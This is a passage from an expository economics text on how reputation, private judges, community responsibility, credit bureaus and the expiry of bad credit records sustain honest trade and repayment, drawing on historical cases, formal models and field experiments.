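Even so, the judge may gain nothing by demanding a payment. Suppose traders expect that anyone who pays once will be asked at every later deal for as much as he could make by cheating. Paying would then make all of a trader's future trade worthless to him. Refusing would lose him only one deal, because he would stay away from the judge this time and trade normally from the next period. The judge would lose his fee for that deal, so he does better not to demand the payment.

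A trader needs more patience to refuse to pay a bribe than to trade honestly under an honest judge. He could pay a small bribe, cheat his current partner, ignore the judgment and give up on future trade. In the example, this is unattractive only if δ is at least 0.61.

A guilty trader could bribe the judge to hide an unpaid judgment. Both would gain, because the trader could then cheat his next partner and share the proceeds with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues think this is the most difficult kind of bribery to prevent, and they do not solve it, which leaves a serious gap in a theory that relies on the judge's record.

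### Who enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs?

The county of Champagne held six fairs a year, rotating among four towns, so the market was almost continuous. The fairs were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that merchants there did not have to query a judge before dealing, but argue that control of entry served the same purpose, since anyone inside had to be in good standing and the authorities would imprison a cheat.

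Greif objects to this in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*. If the fair's court could recognise a cheat and lock him up, the cheat would stay away for fear of prison, whatever other merchants thought of him. Greif also asks how the gatekeepers knew who anyone was. Identity papers had no pictures, forgery was common, and a cheat could send an agent in his place.

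Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) go further in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, concluding that the fairs had no private judges. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts. By the 1170s they were also appointing fair-wardens, the officials Milgrom and colleagues describe as private judges. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people, and litigants could appeal their decisions to higher state courts.

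Town and church courts competed for cases. A charter of 1252 allowed foreign merchants at the Provins fairs to take their cases to the mayor. A local priory had jurisdiction for the first week of the autumn fair, and its court customarily sat until midnight on the last day of that week.

These courts still could not arrest a debtor who had gone home. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that most merchants paid because a defaulter could never safely return to the most profitable market in Europe. This is the payment condition in the table, with fear of arrest replacing fear of a boycott. No other merchant has to know what the debtor did, so nobody has to pay Q to find out. Milgrom and colleagues thought state courts eventually replaced private ones because state courts saved this cost. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the fairs avoided it from the start.

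The idea of a uniform law merchant has also been criticised. *The Medieval Law Merchant* (Kadens 2015) argues that traders had little need for a specialised law, because local governments protected their rights and the trading infrastructure was well developed. It compares the concept to feudalism, which is inaccurate as a whole although its parts contain some truth. *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (Kadens 2004) argued that merchants' customs might have failed without public police power behind them.

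*The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis* (Dyble, 2025) reports that archival research has found virtually no evidence of a universal customary law. In the Middle Ages, the term *lex mercatoria* occurs only in England, where it nearly always refers to special court procedures for merchants.

The model doesn't need a uniform law, only agreement among the traders at one fair on what counts as cheating. The absence of private judges is more damaging, because it removes the main historical example. The model still proves that a judge without force could sustain honest trade, and it specifies the conditions he would have to meet. Almendares, who also mentions the doubts about the history, thinks the model is still useful when the law is too expensive to use.

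### When a whole town answers for a debt

Greif proposes a different explanation of how medieval merchants could trust strangers from other towns. Under what he calls the community responsibility system, a creditor whose debtor defaulted complained to his own town's court. The court demanded compensation from the debtor's town and seized the goods of any of that town's merchants within its reach.

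Suppose a merchant defaults on a debt of 100, and 40 other people from his town each have goods worth 20 in the creditor's town. The court there can hold all of these goods, worth 800 in total. The debtor's town can either pay the 100 and recover it from him, or lose the 800 and all future trade between the two towns. Even if its judges care only about their own citizens, it will pay. The creditor's court will then return the goods, because keeping them would end trade that its own merchants profit from.

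The lender needs only the borrower's name and town, which the borrower's fellow townsmen can confirm, not a record of his past. The system also keeps merchants from defaulting just before they retire. In Greif's model each trader has a limited career, and a borrower acting alone would always default at the end of it. Lenders would therefore refuse to lend to him in his last period, which would give him a reason to default one period earlier, and so on back to the start. A town always has younger members with trade to lose, so it makes the older ones repay their debts.

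When a merchant defaulted, innocent merchants from his town bore the loss first, but they could recover it from him. The charters of Pontefract (1194), Leeds (1208) and Great Yarmouth (1272) required a defaulter to compensate any townsman whose goods had been seized because of him. If he didn't, he faced confiscation and expulsion.

There is much more evidence for this system than for private judges. By 1256, towns with 65% of England's urban population had charters that allowed and regulated such seizures. Of 139 letters on economic matters that the mayor of London exchanged between 1324 and 1333, 59 explicitly mention community responsibility. Thirty-three of the 44 surviving treaties that Florence made up to 1300 also mention it explicitly.

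Edwards and Ogilvie deny that it explains the success of the Champagne fairs. None of the visiting merchants had their own consuls there for the first 60 years, and most groups never did. They find only two threats before 1260 to ban a whole group from the fairs, and neither was over an ordinary commercial debt. Later, the wardens used bans only as a last resort, after sending the debtor's local authorities at least three letters asking them to make him pay.

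In a dispute from 1299–1300, the wardens tried to influence the authorities in London. They asked the mayor to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. When the mayor decided that there was no debt, they threatened to ban the merchants of London rather than those of Florence.

That case fits badly with the idea that a community answers for its own members, but the leverage is the same, since innocent merchants stood to lose their trade unless a court acted. Bans came too late to explain the rise of the fairs. They were also slow, and London stalled the wardens for seven years. These objections about Champagne don't affect Greif's English and Florentine evidence, which is stronger. He dates the system's decline to the late thirteenth century, when merchant communities had become larger, more numerous and more diverse.

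### Private tribunals in the diamond and cotton trades

Modern trade associations provide better-documented examples of private judges. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. Dealers made binding deals with a handshake and the Hebrew and Yiddish words for luck and blessing. Members had to sign an agreement to take disputes to the club's arbitrators. Anyone who went to court instead faced a fine or expulsion.

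The club kept an award secret if the loser paid promptly, so in practice only unpaid awards could harm a dealer's reputation. This closely resembles the record in the model. Expulsion was a serious threat because members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States.

Milgrom and colleagues concede that their model doesn't explain how news of a cheat gets from one trading centre to another. The diamond trade addressed this problem through a world federation of twenty exchanges, including the club. A member of any exchange could trade at all the others, and each exchange had to enforce the others' awards as far as local law allowed. An outsider could trade in the New York hall only if a member introduced him and accepted full financial responsibility for his conduct there, much as a medieval town answered for its merchants.

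Reputation was not enough when misconduct was hard to prove. A buyer's sealed offer normally bound him until one o'clock the next day, but if he changed his mind, he could avoid the seller's calls until it expired, and nobody could easily prove that he had done so on purpose. The club therefore let the seller write his acceptance on the wrapper and have a director certify the time.

Cotton traders have used private tribunals since the mid-1800s. According to Bernstein's 2001 study of the cotton industry, the arbitrators work quickly and cheaply and give written opinions, and the losers generally pay promptly. Traders also use milder sanctions, such as refusing to deal with an offender for a fixed period or spreading a little negative gossip, and then cooperate again. This resembles the temporary ostracism that Ali and Miller recommend. Bernstein adds that leniency is less risky under the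 private system. Under American commercial law, a trader who overlooks a breach may weaken his position in a later lawsuit, because courts consider how the parties have behaved in the past.

These cases show that private judges can enforce contracts in a trade whose members can't easily do business outside it, but not that private judges can replace the state. Courts treat the diamond dealers' arbitration agreement as binding and refuse to hear the disputes it covers, so public law keeps members from suing instead of going to the tribunal. Bernstein also regards the diamond industry as unusual in its ability to enforce its own rules, which makes it a poor guide to markets in general.

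### Community punishment or specialised enforcers?

*Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that when a community can appoint someone with real power to punish, adding a boycott to that person's punishments can make matters worse.

In the basic model, several producers work for one another's benefit, and one enforcer can spend effort to harm anyone who shirks. The enforcer produces nothing himself, but he shares in the benefits of cooperation. Everyone sees what everyone else does. The enforcer would rather avoid the effort of punishing, so the producers threaten to stop cooperating permanently if he fails to punish a shirker.

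The effort the enforcer will put into a punishment therefore depends on how much cooperation he expects afterwards. A boycott of the shirker reduces that cooperation, because in this model the producers can withhold work from her only by withholding it from him too. If they cut back enough that the shirker and the enforcer each lose 1 unit, he will spend 1 unit less on punishing her. If each unit he spends does more than 1 unit of harm to her, the boycott reduces her total punishment.

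If the enforcer is effective enough, he should punish once, as severely as he is willing to, and everyone else should resume cooperating immediately. If he is less effective, it is best to combine his punishment with some withdrawal of cooperation. When the group can exclude the offender alone, this withdrawal takes the form of ostracism.

Effective enforcement can also support far more cooperation. Under community punishment, a producer weighs her effort in every period against the benefits she receives in every period. An enforcer weighs the effort of punishing once against the benefits of cooperation in all later periods. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, and 1 unit of harm for each unit of the enforcer's effort, enforcers can induce producers to exert 20 times as much effort for a given benefit as community punishment can.

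A group is better off without an enforcer if he is extremely ineffective. With ten producers and the same δ, the paper's formula guarantees that the group is better off without him only if each unit he spends does less than about 0.005 units of harm. Larger and more patient groups have more to gain from appointing an enforcer.

Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, find that communities and courts tend to support different kinds of transaction, but that the existence of courts weakens community enforcement. This is probably because a merchant shunned by his community can still do business under the protection of a court.

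Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcers answer to the community they police, and so, to a degree, did the counts of Champagne. They earned large revenues from the fairs and would have lost them if merchants had stopped trusting their courts. After the king of France took over the county in 1285, his officials arrested Italian merchants to extract payments and, in 1297, confiscated the goods of the Flemish. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99 and about 1,760 around 1310. Edwards and Ogilvie blame these policies for the decline. Merchants punished the king by taking their trade elsewhere, but the risk of losing it had not restrained him when he wanted money for his wars.

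## Did credit records make borrowers repay?

Maghribi merchants warned one another about agents by letter. Credit bureaus sell the same kind of warning to lenders who have never met the borrower or each other. Experiments show that borrowers default less when they know lenders share records. But lenders also use the records to choose safer customers, which lowers defaults even if no borrower becomes more likely to repay.

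### From members' warnings to reports for sale

In 1776, London tradesmen founded the Society of Guardians for the Protection of Trade Against Swindlers and Sharpers, through which they shared warnings. It had about 550 members in 1812, according to Quartz's *Meet the gossipy 18th century deadbeat hunters*. The historian Rowena Olegario's *Credit-Reporting Agencies* describes another society, founded in 1801 for shops with wealthy customers in the West End, which grew to around 2,000 members. Members told one another about their customers but did not sell the information to outsiders.

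American wholesalers sold on credit to shopkeepers scattered across the country, many of whom moved from state to state. The wholesalers relied on letters of recommendation, which were easy to abuse. *The Untold History of Transparency* (Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage, 2014) quotes an 1861 essay about a man who wrote a trader a letter of recommendation, then privately warned one of its recipients against the trader.

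Bunk's *Rate the Room* recounts that Lewis Tappan, a New York textile merchant who had failed in the panic of 1837, founded the Mercantile Agency in 1841. It later became R. G. Dun & Co. and eventually Dun & Bradstreet. Its correspondents, mostly local attorneys, reported on the merchants in their towns. The agency paid them no fee but gave them the work of collecting subscribers' overdue debts. Agencies also warned correspondents that word of late or inaccurate reports would spread through the network and that they would lose business.

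The reports went to a local branch and then to New York. The economist Daniel Klein, who published a model of credit information sharing in 1992, calls this a "hub and spoke" system. Like the small-world network that Bernstein found among the Maghribis, it needs far fewer links than direct exchange between every pair of lenders.

Tappan charged subscribers $50 to $300 a year, depending on their revenue. Olegario reproduces a report from the 1850s on the firm Jones, Smith & Brown. It put Jones's wealth at about $25,000 but accounted for only $5,000 of it, in unmortgaged property. Smith had failed in an earlier business, but the report's writer did not hold this against him because he had "settled honorably".

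The early agencies had only anecdotes about how promptly people paid. They reported on character instead, including honesty, thrift, energy, drinking and gambling. They generally left out churchgoing and marital infidelity and mentioned religion only if the merchant was Jewish. They then condensed their opinions of each merchant's capital and character into grades. R. G. Dun's reference book listed 20,268 businesses in 1859 and almost 1.3 million in 1900.

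These grades predicted business failure only some of the time, according to a study by Bruce Carruthers and Barry Cohen that Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage cite. The study compared ratings from 1875–77 with failures up to 1884.

Records of actual payments came later. The National Association of Credit Men, founded in 1896, encouraged competing firms to exchange them (Olegario, *Birth of the Credit Man, 1890-1920*). Organisations that reported on consumers had appeared by 1870. They drew on shops' own ledgers rather than on informants. Retail credit managers formed a national association in 1912 and a national network of bureaus by 1940 (Lauer 2008, *The Good Consumer*). From the 1950s, larger companies bought up the local bureaus, which led to Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three that now dominate the American market.

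### Who paid for a false report?

An inaccurate report could ruin a merchant who had never seen it. Agencies tried to keep reports from the merchants described in them, and Dun issued its reference books with a lock and key. In 1851 two Ohio merchants sued Tappan's agency for libel because it had wrongly reported that their firm was about to fail. The agency claimed privilege, a defence that protects certain communications even if they are false. The judge rejected this defence because so many clerks and subscribers could see the report.

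In *Ormsby v. Douglass* (1868), a court accepted the same defence for reports made properly and without malice. Olegario concludes that the courts gradually came to protect the agencies while curbing their worst conduct. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage disagree. They found a brief from around 1907 in Dun's archive in which the firm's own lawyers judged this protection limited at best. They argue that the agencies grew in spite of the courts, by settling claims, corrupting opponents and paying for favourable accounts of the law. Published judgments don't cover the disputes that firms settled, so the archive is probably the better guide to how safe the agencies felt.

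*Minter v. Bradstreet* shows how a hostile correspondent could use credit reports to harm merchants. William Parmerlee, an attorney in Sedalia, Missouri, reported on local merchants for Bradstreet, Dun's main rival. In 1890 the Minter brothers dropped him as their lawyer, and he vowed to ruin them within 90 days. He sent in damaging reports, and creditors began calling in their loans. The brothers showed Bradstreet's managers their full accounts, but the rumours kept returning, and they did not secure a verdict until 1903.

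Parmerlee also expected to get collection work if a merchant failed, so the arrangement that gave agencies cheap reports could let an informant profit from the failure. In the model by Milgrom and colleagues, a trader could escape a dishonest judge by giving up a single deal, but the Minters could not stop their creditors from reading Bradstreet's reports.

### Why would a lender help its rivals?

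A lender that shares information about its customers with rivals may lose the reliable ones, but what it learns about the rivals' customers helps it avoid bad risks. In a 1993 paper, Pagano and Jappelli found that lenders are most likely to share when borrowers are numerous, varied and mobile, and when established lenders have little fear of new competitors. *The Emergence of Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Brown and Zehnder, 2008) supports part of this with a laboratory experiment, in which lenders shared information more often when they could not otherwise tell good borrowers from bad.

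*Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (Padilla and Pagano, 1999) describes another motive, from a model the two had published in 1997. If only one bank knows that a customer is reliable, it can overcharge him, because its rivals would treat him as an average risk. If he expects this, he has less reason to make his business succeed. By sharing what it knows, the bank commits itself to charging him a competitive rate later, so he tries harder and is less likely to default.

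Lenders lose less by sharing information about bad customers than about good ones, because they don't want to keep the bad ones. Defaults are also easier to verify than a banker's opinion of someone's ability. In the late 1990s, private bureaus pooled information about defaults in all 30 countries where they operated, but pooled other information about borrowers in only 18.

A bureau's rules can also reduce lenders' fear of losing customers. In Guatemala, several microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people, set up a bureau called Crediref. *The Supply and Demand Side Impacts of Credit Market Information* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2006) explains that only lenders who contributed records could consult the bureau, although prospective members got a six-month trial. The bureau also concealed which lender had made each loan, so nobody could pick out the most selective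 lender's customers.

### Why sharing less can discipline borrowers more

Padilla and Pagano (1999) examine whether lenders should share everything they know or only who has defaulted. Suppose each borrower needs a loan of 100 for a project in each of two periods. A successful project yields 200 and a failed one yields nothing. Capable borrowers, who make up 80% of the total, succeed 90% of the time, and the others always fail.

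Lenders obtain funds at no interest and compete for new customers until they expect no profit over the two periods. At first they can't tell the two types apart, but by the second period each lender knows which of its own customers are capable. The paper's formulas then give what a capable borrower owes on each loan if the project succeeds:

| What lenders share | First loan | Second loan, after repaying the first | Second loan, after defaulting on the first |
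|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 111 | 139 | 139 |
| Defaults only | 130 | 111 | 200 |
| Everything | 139 | 111 | 111 |

If lenders share nothing, an outside lender would have to charge 139 to break even on a mixed group of borrowers, since only 72% of them would repay. So a lender that knows its current borrower is capable can still charge him almost 139. If lenders share everything, they all know he is capable, and competition lowers the charge to 111 whether or not he defaulted before.

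If lenders share only defaults, a borrower who repaid must be capable, so he also pays 111. Of every 100 first-time borrowers, however, 28 default, and only 8 of those 28 are capable. An outside lender would have to charge a defaulter 389 to break even. The project can yield only 200, so the outside lender refuses, and the current lender can demand the full 200.

A default therefore costs a capable borrower 89 on his next loan if lenders share only defaults, and nothing under the other two arrangements. He owes an average of 250 over the two loans under all three, but raising his chance of success by one percentage point is worth 2.30 to him when lenders share only defaults and 1.50 otherwise. Sharing only defaults gives him more reason to work hard, and as defaults fall, competition lowers interest rates.

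Full sharing removes this incentive because lenders learn that a capable defaulter was merely unlucky. In Li and Lukyanov's model of marks for cheating, judging character similarly conflicted with deterring bad conduct.

The penalty can also be so harsh that borrowers put more effort into avoiding default than it is worth. Padilla and Pagano suggest that a bureau could soften the penalty by revealing the ability of some capable borrowers, chosen at random.

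The result depends on competition for new customers. In the 1997 model, lenders keep the profits from their private knowledge, and sharing information about ability does make borrowers work harder. Fuller records also help lenders choose borrowers. Olegario cites a study of bank card applications in which detailed bureau records of both good and bad payments predicted risk up to 52% better than application forms alone. So a bureau designed to discourage default may keep a shorter record than one designed to identify good borrowers.

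### Better behaviour or better borrowers?

Jappelli and Pagano (2000) found that bank lending is higher and credit risk lower in countries where lenders share information. But these countries may differ in other ways that affect repayment. The published version of the study covered 39 countries, and *The Effect of Borrower Information Sharing on Delinquencies* describes that version's results on defaults as mixed. Experiments provide better evidence of how records affect repayment.

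Brown and Zehnder (2007), in *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, set up a laboratory credit market in which nobody could force borrowers to repay. When borrowers and lenders could not deal with each other repeatedly, lenders rightly expected defaults, and the market collapsed. Introducing a credit registry significantly increased repayment and lending.

When borrowers and lenders could deal with each other repeatedly, the registry had a negligible effect on repayment, because the prospect of another loan from the same lender was enough to make borrowers repay. This fits the theory that a shared record adds most where the threat of losing one partner's future business is weak. Brown and Zehnder's 2006 working paper adds that the registry still led to fewer lasting relationships in this setting and left lenders less able to profit from them.

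De Janvry and colleagues separated the lender's response to shared records from the borrowers' response in a real market. Genesis Empresarial, one of Guatemala's largest microfinance lenders, connected its 39 branches to Crediref in stages between March 2002 and January 2003 without telling its borrowers. Because borrowers didn't know about the records, any early effect had to come from the lender's decisions.

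Genesis expelled many more of its existing clients, chose better new ones and expanded its lending faster. The terms it offered continuing borrowers changed little. Luoto, McIntosh and Wydick (2005) found that the share of lending in arrears fell by 2 to 3.5 percentage points within six months of a branch starting to use the bureau. Since borrowers still knew nothing about the bureau, this improvement came from Genesis's choice of borrowers rather than from borrowers changing their behaviour. But branches did not join in random order, so other differences between them may have contributed.

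Between June and November 2004, trainers from Genesis explained the bureau to randomly chosen groups of borrowers. Nearly half of Genesis's clients were illiterate, so the course relied on pictures. After the course, groups of three to five people who were liable for one another's loans repaid better. Some of the improvement came from members' own behaviour and some from groups changing their membership, in effect choosing whom to borrow with.

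The course also encouraged people to borrow elsewhere. Experienced clients improved their credit records, while less experienced ones took on too much debt with other lenders and damaged theirs. Weaker borrowers, particularly women, were more likely to lose access to credit, according to J-PAL's *Providing Credit Information to Borrowers to Improve Repayment in Guatemala*.

Two more recent randomised field experiments measured the effect on behaviour more clearly. Default rates fell by 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points among borrowers who were warned that their lender would report their repayment to a public credit registry. The effect was about the same whether the warning came before or after they took the loan. A warning after the loan can't change who borrows, so the improvement must come mostly from borrowers' behaviour. The warnings also made people more willing to take loans, apparently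 because they expected a good record to help them get credit elsewhere.

Incentives seem to work less well once someone has defaulted. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* reports a trial among people in sub-Saharan Africa with overdue digital loans. Telling them that full repayment would restore their access to credit had no effect on average. Offering a repayment plan increased the share of people who made any payment, from 16% to 25%. Many may have wanted to regain access but been unable to pay the whole debt at once.

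### Errors, newcomers and uses outside lending

Credit agencies continued to make errors after the nineteenth century. In 1985 the US Supreme Court upheld a $350,000 award against Dun & Bradstreet, which had wrongly reported that a construction contractor had filed for bankruptcy. To correct mistakes, bureaus may give consumers free copies of their files, ask lenders to check disputed entries, or suspend lenders who repeatedly send in bad data. Olegario noted in about 2000 that nobody had systematically studied how well these methods worked.

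Errors can harm many borrowers without much weakening the incentive to repay. Suppose that in the earlier example, with default-only sharing, one in ten repaid loans appears on file as a default. Repaying then saves a capable borrower an average of 80 on the second loan instead of 89. But of every 352 people marked as defaulters, 72 repaid their first loan, and those 72 each owe 89 more on the second.

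The current lender gains from such a mistake, because it can charge a good customer 200 when no one else will lend to him. Padilla and Pagano note that this tempts lenders to misreport good customers. They suggest that courts or bureaus check a file when the borrower asks and punish lenders who misreport. That only helps borrowers who know what their files contain.

Sharing can also make a first loan harder to get. In the example, newcomers owe 111 on their first loan if lenders share nothing and 139 if they share everything. Lenders who keep information to themselves can afford to lose money on new customers because they expect to profit from the good ones later. With full sharing, lenders will lend to newcomers only if capable borrowers succeed at least 62.5% of the time, compared with about 56% with no sharing.

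However, John Barron and Michael Staten, whom Olegario cites, argue that bureau records have given millions of American households credit that lenders would have refused them a generation earlier. Genesis also took on new clients more successfully after it joined Crediref. Records probably help reliable people whom lenders would otherwise overlook, but make it harder for others to get started.

The three large American credit bureaus now track nearly all adults, according to Lauer's later book *Creditworthy* (quoted in Perspectives on History, 2017). But people with little in their files may still be refused loans. Some lenders offer credit-builder loans, in which borrowers build a record by making the payments before they receive the money.

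Lauer's dissertation lists employers, insurers, landlords, utility companies, tax assessors and the police among those who came to use credit records for their own purposes. American law limits access to those with a "permissible purpose", but this group includes employers, insurers and landlords as well as lenders. When employers and landlords also turn people away over bad credit records, borrowers lose more by defaulting, which may make them more likely to repay. But this can also make repayment harder, because someone who falls behind on a loan after losing a job may then find it harder to get a new job.

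A lender can reasonably use past defaults to judge the risk of another default, but an employer needs evidence that past defaults predict something relevant to the job. The experiments on repayment don't provide that evidence.

Some countries give people more control over their files. When Olegario wrote, Portuguese bureaus needed people's consent to collect or sell their credit data, and people could withdraw that consent at any time. Such a rule protects privacy, but it could also let defaulters hide their records. Lenders might respond by treating anyone who withheld consent as a bad risk.

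## What happens when bad records expire?

Most countries with credit bureaus make them delete bad records after a set time. *Community Enforcement of Trust* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2018) cites a count of 113 countries with bureaus, 90% of which had such a limit. A limit shortens the punishment for default, so we would expect more people to default. But it also gives people who have defaulted a reason to behave, because someone who can never recover a good name loses nothing by cheating again.

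### What a clean trader and a marked trader stand to lose

Suppose an honest trader earns 1 per period and δ is 0.95. A trader who cheats gets a mark, and nobody deals with him for as long as it lasts. If someone does deal with him by mistake and he cheats again, the mark starts afresh. The table gives the largest gain from cheating that he will turn down:

| How long a mark lasts | Clean record | First period of a mark | Last period of a mark |
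|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | 19 | 0 | – |
| 10 periods | 7.6 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| 5 periods | 4.3 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 2 periods | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A permanent mark is by far the best deterrent for a trader with a clean record, but it gives a marked trader no reason to be honest. If the mark lasts five periods, a recent offender still has little to lose by cheating, because honesty only brings his clean record one period closer. In the last period of the mark, he has as much to lose as a trader with a clean record.

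Li and Lukyanov's model isolates the harm from forgetting. People in the model deal only twice, so an offender has no later career to protect and forgiveness can't improve his conduct. In the earlier example, strategic newcomers all end up cooperating if people expect more than 24% of them to cooperate. If the record-keeper clears one mark in 20 before the next partner sees it, that threshold rises to 42%. Clearing one in ten raises it to 76%. If the record-keeper clears more than one in nine, every strategic newcomer cheats, whatever people expect.

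### Why a second chance can make someone work harder

*Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2007) identifies a benefit of forgetting that works through interest rates. In its model, summarised in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (Bos and Nakamura, 2014), safe borrowers never default. Risky borrowers run projects that are worth funding only if they put in effort. Lenders can't tell the two apart until a risky borrower defaults.

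For example, a risky borrower might want a single loan of 100 for a project that yields 150 or nothing. He succeeds 90% of the time with effort and 50% without, and the effort costs him the equivalent of 17. Lenders who know he is risky but expect him to make the effort need a repayment of 111 to break even. He would keep 39 after a success, so raising his chance of success by 40 percentage points is worth only 15.6 to him, less than the 17 that effort costs him. He won't make the effort, and since lenders can foresee this, nobody lends to him.

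Suppose the bureau deletes his old default, and 80% of borrowers with clean records are safe. Lenders charge all of them 102. He would keep 48 after a success, so effort is worth 19 to him, and he makes the effort. The safe borrowers pay for this, because they would owe only 100 if lenders could identify them.

When a borrower takes out several loans, deletion also reduces the penalty for the first default. Elul and Gottardi find that some forgetting is still best if borrowers are patient enough and low effort isn't too wasteful. They also show that no lender would agree to it voluntarily, so the law has to require it. A lender who could see an old default would want to use it, even if borrowers and lenders together would do better without the information.

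Letting records expire can also help when people change. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's *Memory and Markets* (2024), each seller's quality varies at random over time and buyers leave feedback. If average quality is low, keeping all records forever eventually destroys the market.

Suppose that 40% of sellers are good at any time, and that buyers want at least a 50% chance of getting a good one. A seller with a bad record may have improved since, but as time passes the chance that he is good only climbs back towards 40%, so buyers never try him and never find out. Sellers with good records keep trading until they turn bad and are shut out too, so eventually all trade stops.

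Deleting records can restart trade by mixing sellers who had bad records with better ones. Suppose half the sellers without a record had bad records that expired, and 38% of them are now good. The other half had good records that expired, and 80% of them are still good. On average, 59% of sellers without a record are good, so buyers are willing to try them. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that the best policy keeps positive records for a short time and negative ones for a long time, but not forever. The example suggests this is because good sellers raise the group's average only after they lose their records, while recent failures would lower it.

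Credit laws in Sweden and the United States make bureaus forget only bad information, as Bos and Nakamura point out. They cite a 1995 model by James Vercammen in which forgetting good conduct can also help, because one default hardly damages a very strong reputation.

### Why lenders forgive too early

A time limit also affects lending before the record expires. For the punishment to work, lenders must refuse the defaulter until then, but Bhaskar and Thomas show that they may have no reason to.

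In the model, each borrower and lender meet only once. A loan is worth 1 to each side if the borrower intends to repay, although she may still fail to, with probability λ. If she defaults on purpose, she gains an extra g and the lender loses ℓ. Other lenders can't tell deliberate default from bad luck, so they have to punish both.

When δ = 0.95, λ = 5% and g = 2, a borrower with a clean record repays only if a default would exclude her for at least three periods. If exclusion lasts exactly three periods, 87% of borrowers are in good standing at any time.

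But a lender cares only about the loan in front of him, and he will make it if he thinks the borrower will repay. If lenders can see her whole history, they can follow a rule that excludes her for three periods, whatever she does during them. She would then have no reason to repay a loan made in those periods, so lenders refuse her out of self-interest, which keeps the punishment going. Lenders need the whole history to apply this rule because they have to know whether each default happened while she was in good standing or already excluded.

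Now suppose that the bureau deletes each default after three periods and shows lenders the exact date of each remaining one. If a borrower in the last period of her exclusion repays, she will have a clean record next period, just like a borrower who already has one. She will therefore repay, so a lender who sees the date will lend to her. That cuts the exclusion to two periods, which can deter a gain of at most 1.6, so borrowers with clean records default as well and lending stops.

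Keeping records for longer doesn't help. With a ten-period memory, lenders would forgive in the tenth period, then in the ninth, and so on until exclusion was too short to deter anyone. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that lending collapses under any limited memory of this kind, if we exclude equilibria that rely on exact indifference, such as Takahashi's.

Their remedy is to give lenders less information. Suppose the bureau reveals only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last three periods, not when. A third of the borrowers with a default on record are in the last period before it expires and would repay, while the rest would default again. A lender who can't tell them apart does best to refuse them all if ℓ is above 0.5.

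If loans are more profitable, the lender will lend to excluded borrowers anyway. With ℓ = 0.3, longer exclusion eventually works, but on these numbers it has to last more than 130 periods, and at that length only 13% of borrowers are in good standing. Longer exclusion backfires at first because more of the excluded borrowers are close enough to the end of their exclusion that they would repay a loan.

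It is better for lenders to lend to some marked borrowers. Those who get a loan early in their exclusion default again and restart it, which makes the marked group riskier and other lenders more reluctant to lend to it. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that exclusion then never has to last longer than the minimum that deters default. Lenders may still earn little because so many borrowers are marked.

A small application cost also helps, because among borrowers with bad records, those who plan to default gain more from a loan and so are more willing to apply. Lenders therefore have good reason to distrust any applicant with a bad record.

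Swedish credit files are close to the recommended design because they show that a person has a default on record but not when it happened. American reports have shown the date of a bankruptcy, but American lenders have kept lending. Real borrowers differ in how risky they are, and Bhaskar and Thomas note that this gives lenders another reason to avoid people with bad records.

### What happened when American bankruptcies disappeared

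American credit bureaus have to stop reporting a bankruptcy after ten years. The timing of the deletion doesn't depend on the borrower's recent behavior, so it works as a natural experiment. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) used data from 1994 to 1997 to follow 44,353 people who had gone through Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which cancels most debts, and 20,000 people with no bankruptcy on file. He compared changes in the tenth year after bankruptcy with changes in other years.

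The gains went to former bankrupts who had since rebuilt their credit. When the record disappeared, those with scores between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the general population moved ahead of another 19% of that population. In a slightly wider group with relatively high scores, credit card limits rose by about $1,800 more than the usual trend. People with very low scores gained almost nothing, because the rest of their file still deterred lenders.

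The improvement in credit scores disappeared within a year. By September 1997, people whose bankruptcy records had expired scored about 8 points lower than their 1994 scores predicted. They also owed about $8,200 more than expected and were more likely to be at least 30 days late on a debt. Lenders bore the cost of the late payments, and some borrowers ended up in more financial trouble than before.

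Musto measured these longer-run effects by comparing former bankrupts with people who had started with similar scores but had no bankruptcy on file. Some of the gap may therefore come from lasting differences between the groups that the scores didn't capture. The study also can't show how the ten-year limit affects people before they reach it. Musto suggests that the prospect of a clean file may make former bankrupts more careful, but may also make bankruptcy more attractive.

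Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Mahoney and Song studied the same kind of deletion in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, using differences in when people's bankruptcy records disappear. After deletion, credit scores rose sharply and people borrowed more on credit cards and mortgages. According to Bhaskar and Thomas, the rise in scores implied that the risk of default had fallen by 3 percentage points, from 32%. The borrowers themselves had not changed, so only the risk visible to lenders had fallen. In a later version of the paper, deleted bankruptcies were still strongly associated with bad outcomes in the credit market.

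The same study linked bankruptcy files to tax records and found that deletion had no effect on employment or earnings. Hidden bankruptcies did not predict how people fared at work either. So it seems an employer can learn very little about a worker from a past bankruptcy.

### Six months less in Sweden

In October 2003, Sweden shortened the time its main credit bureau kept records of unpaid debts. Before then, the bureau deleted each record at the end of the calendar year in which it turned three years old, so records lasted 42 months on average. After the change, it deleted each record exactly three years after the missed payment.

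Bos and Nakamura compared people who last defaulted between January and August 2001, who got the shorter period, with people who had defaulted in the same months of 2000. Their random sample contained only 150 people in the first group and 113 in the second, so they repeated the comparison with 2,584 and 2,035 people who had used pawnshops.

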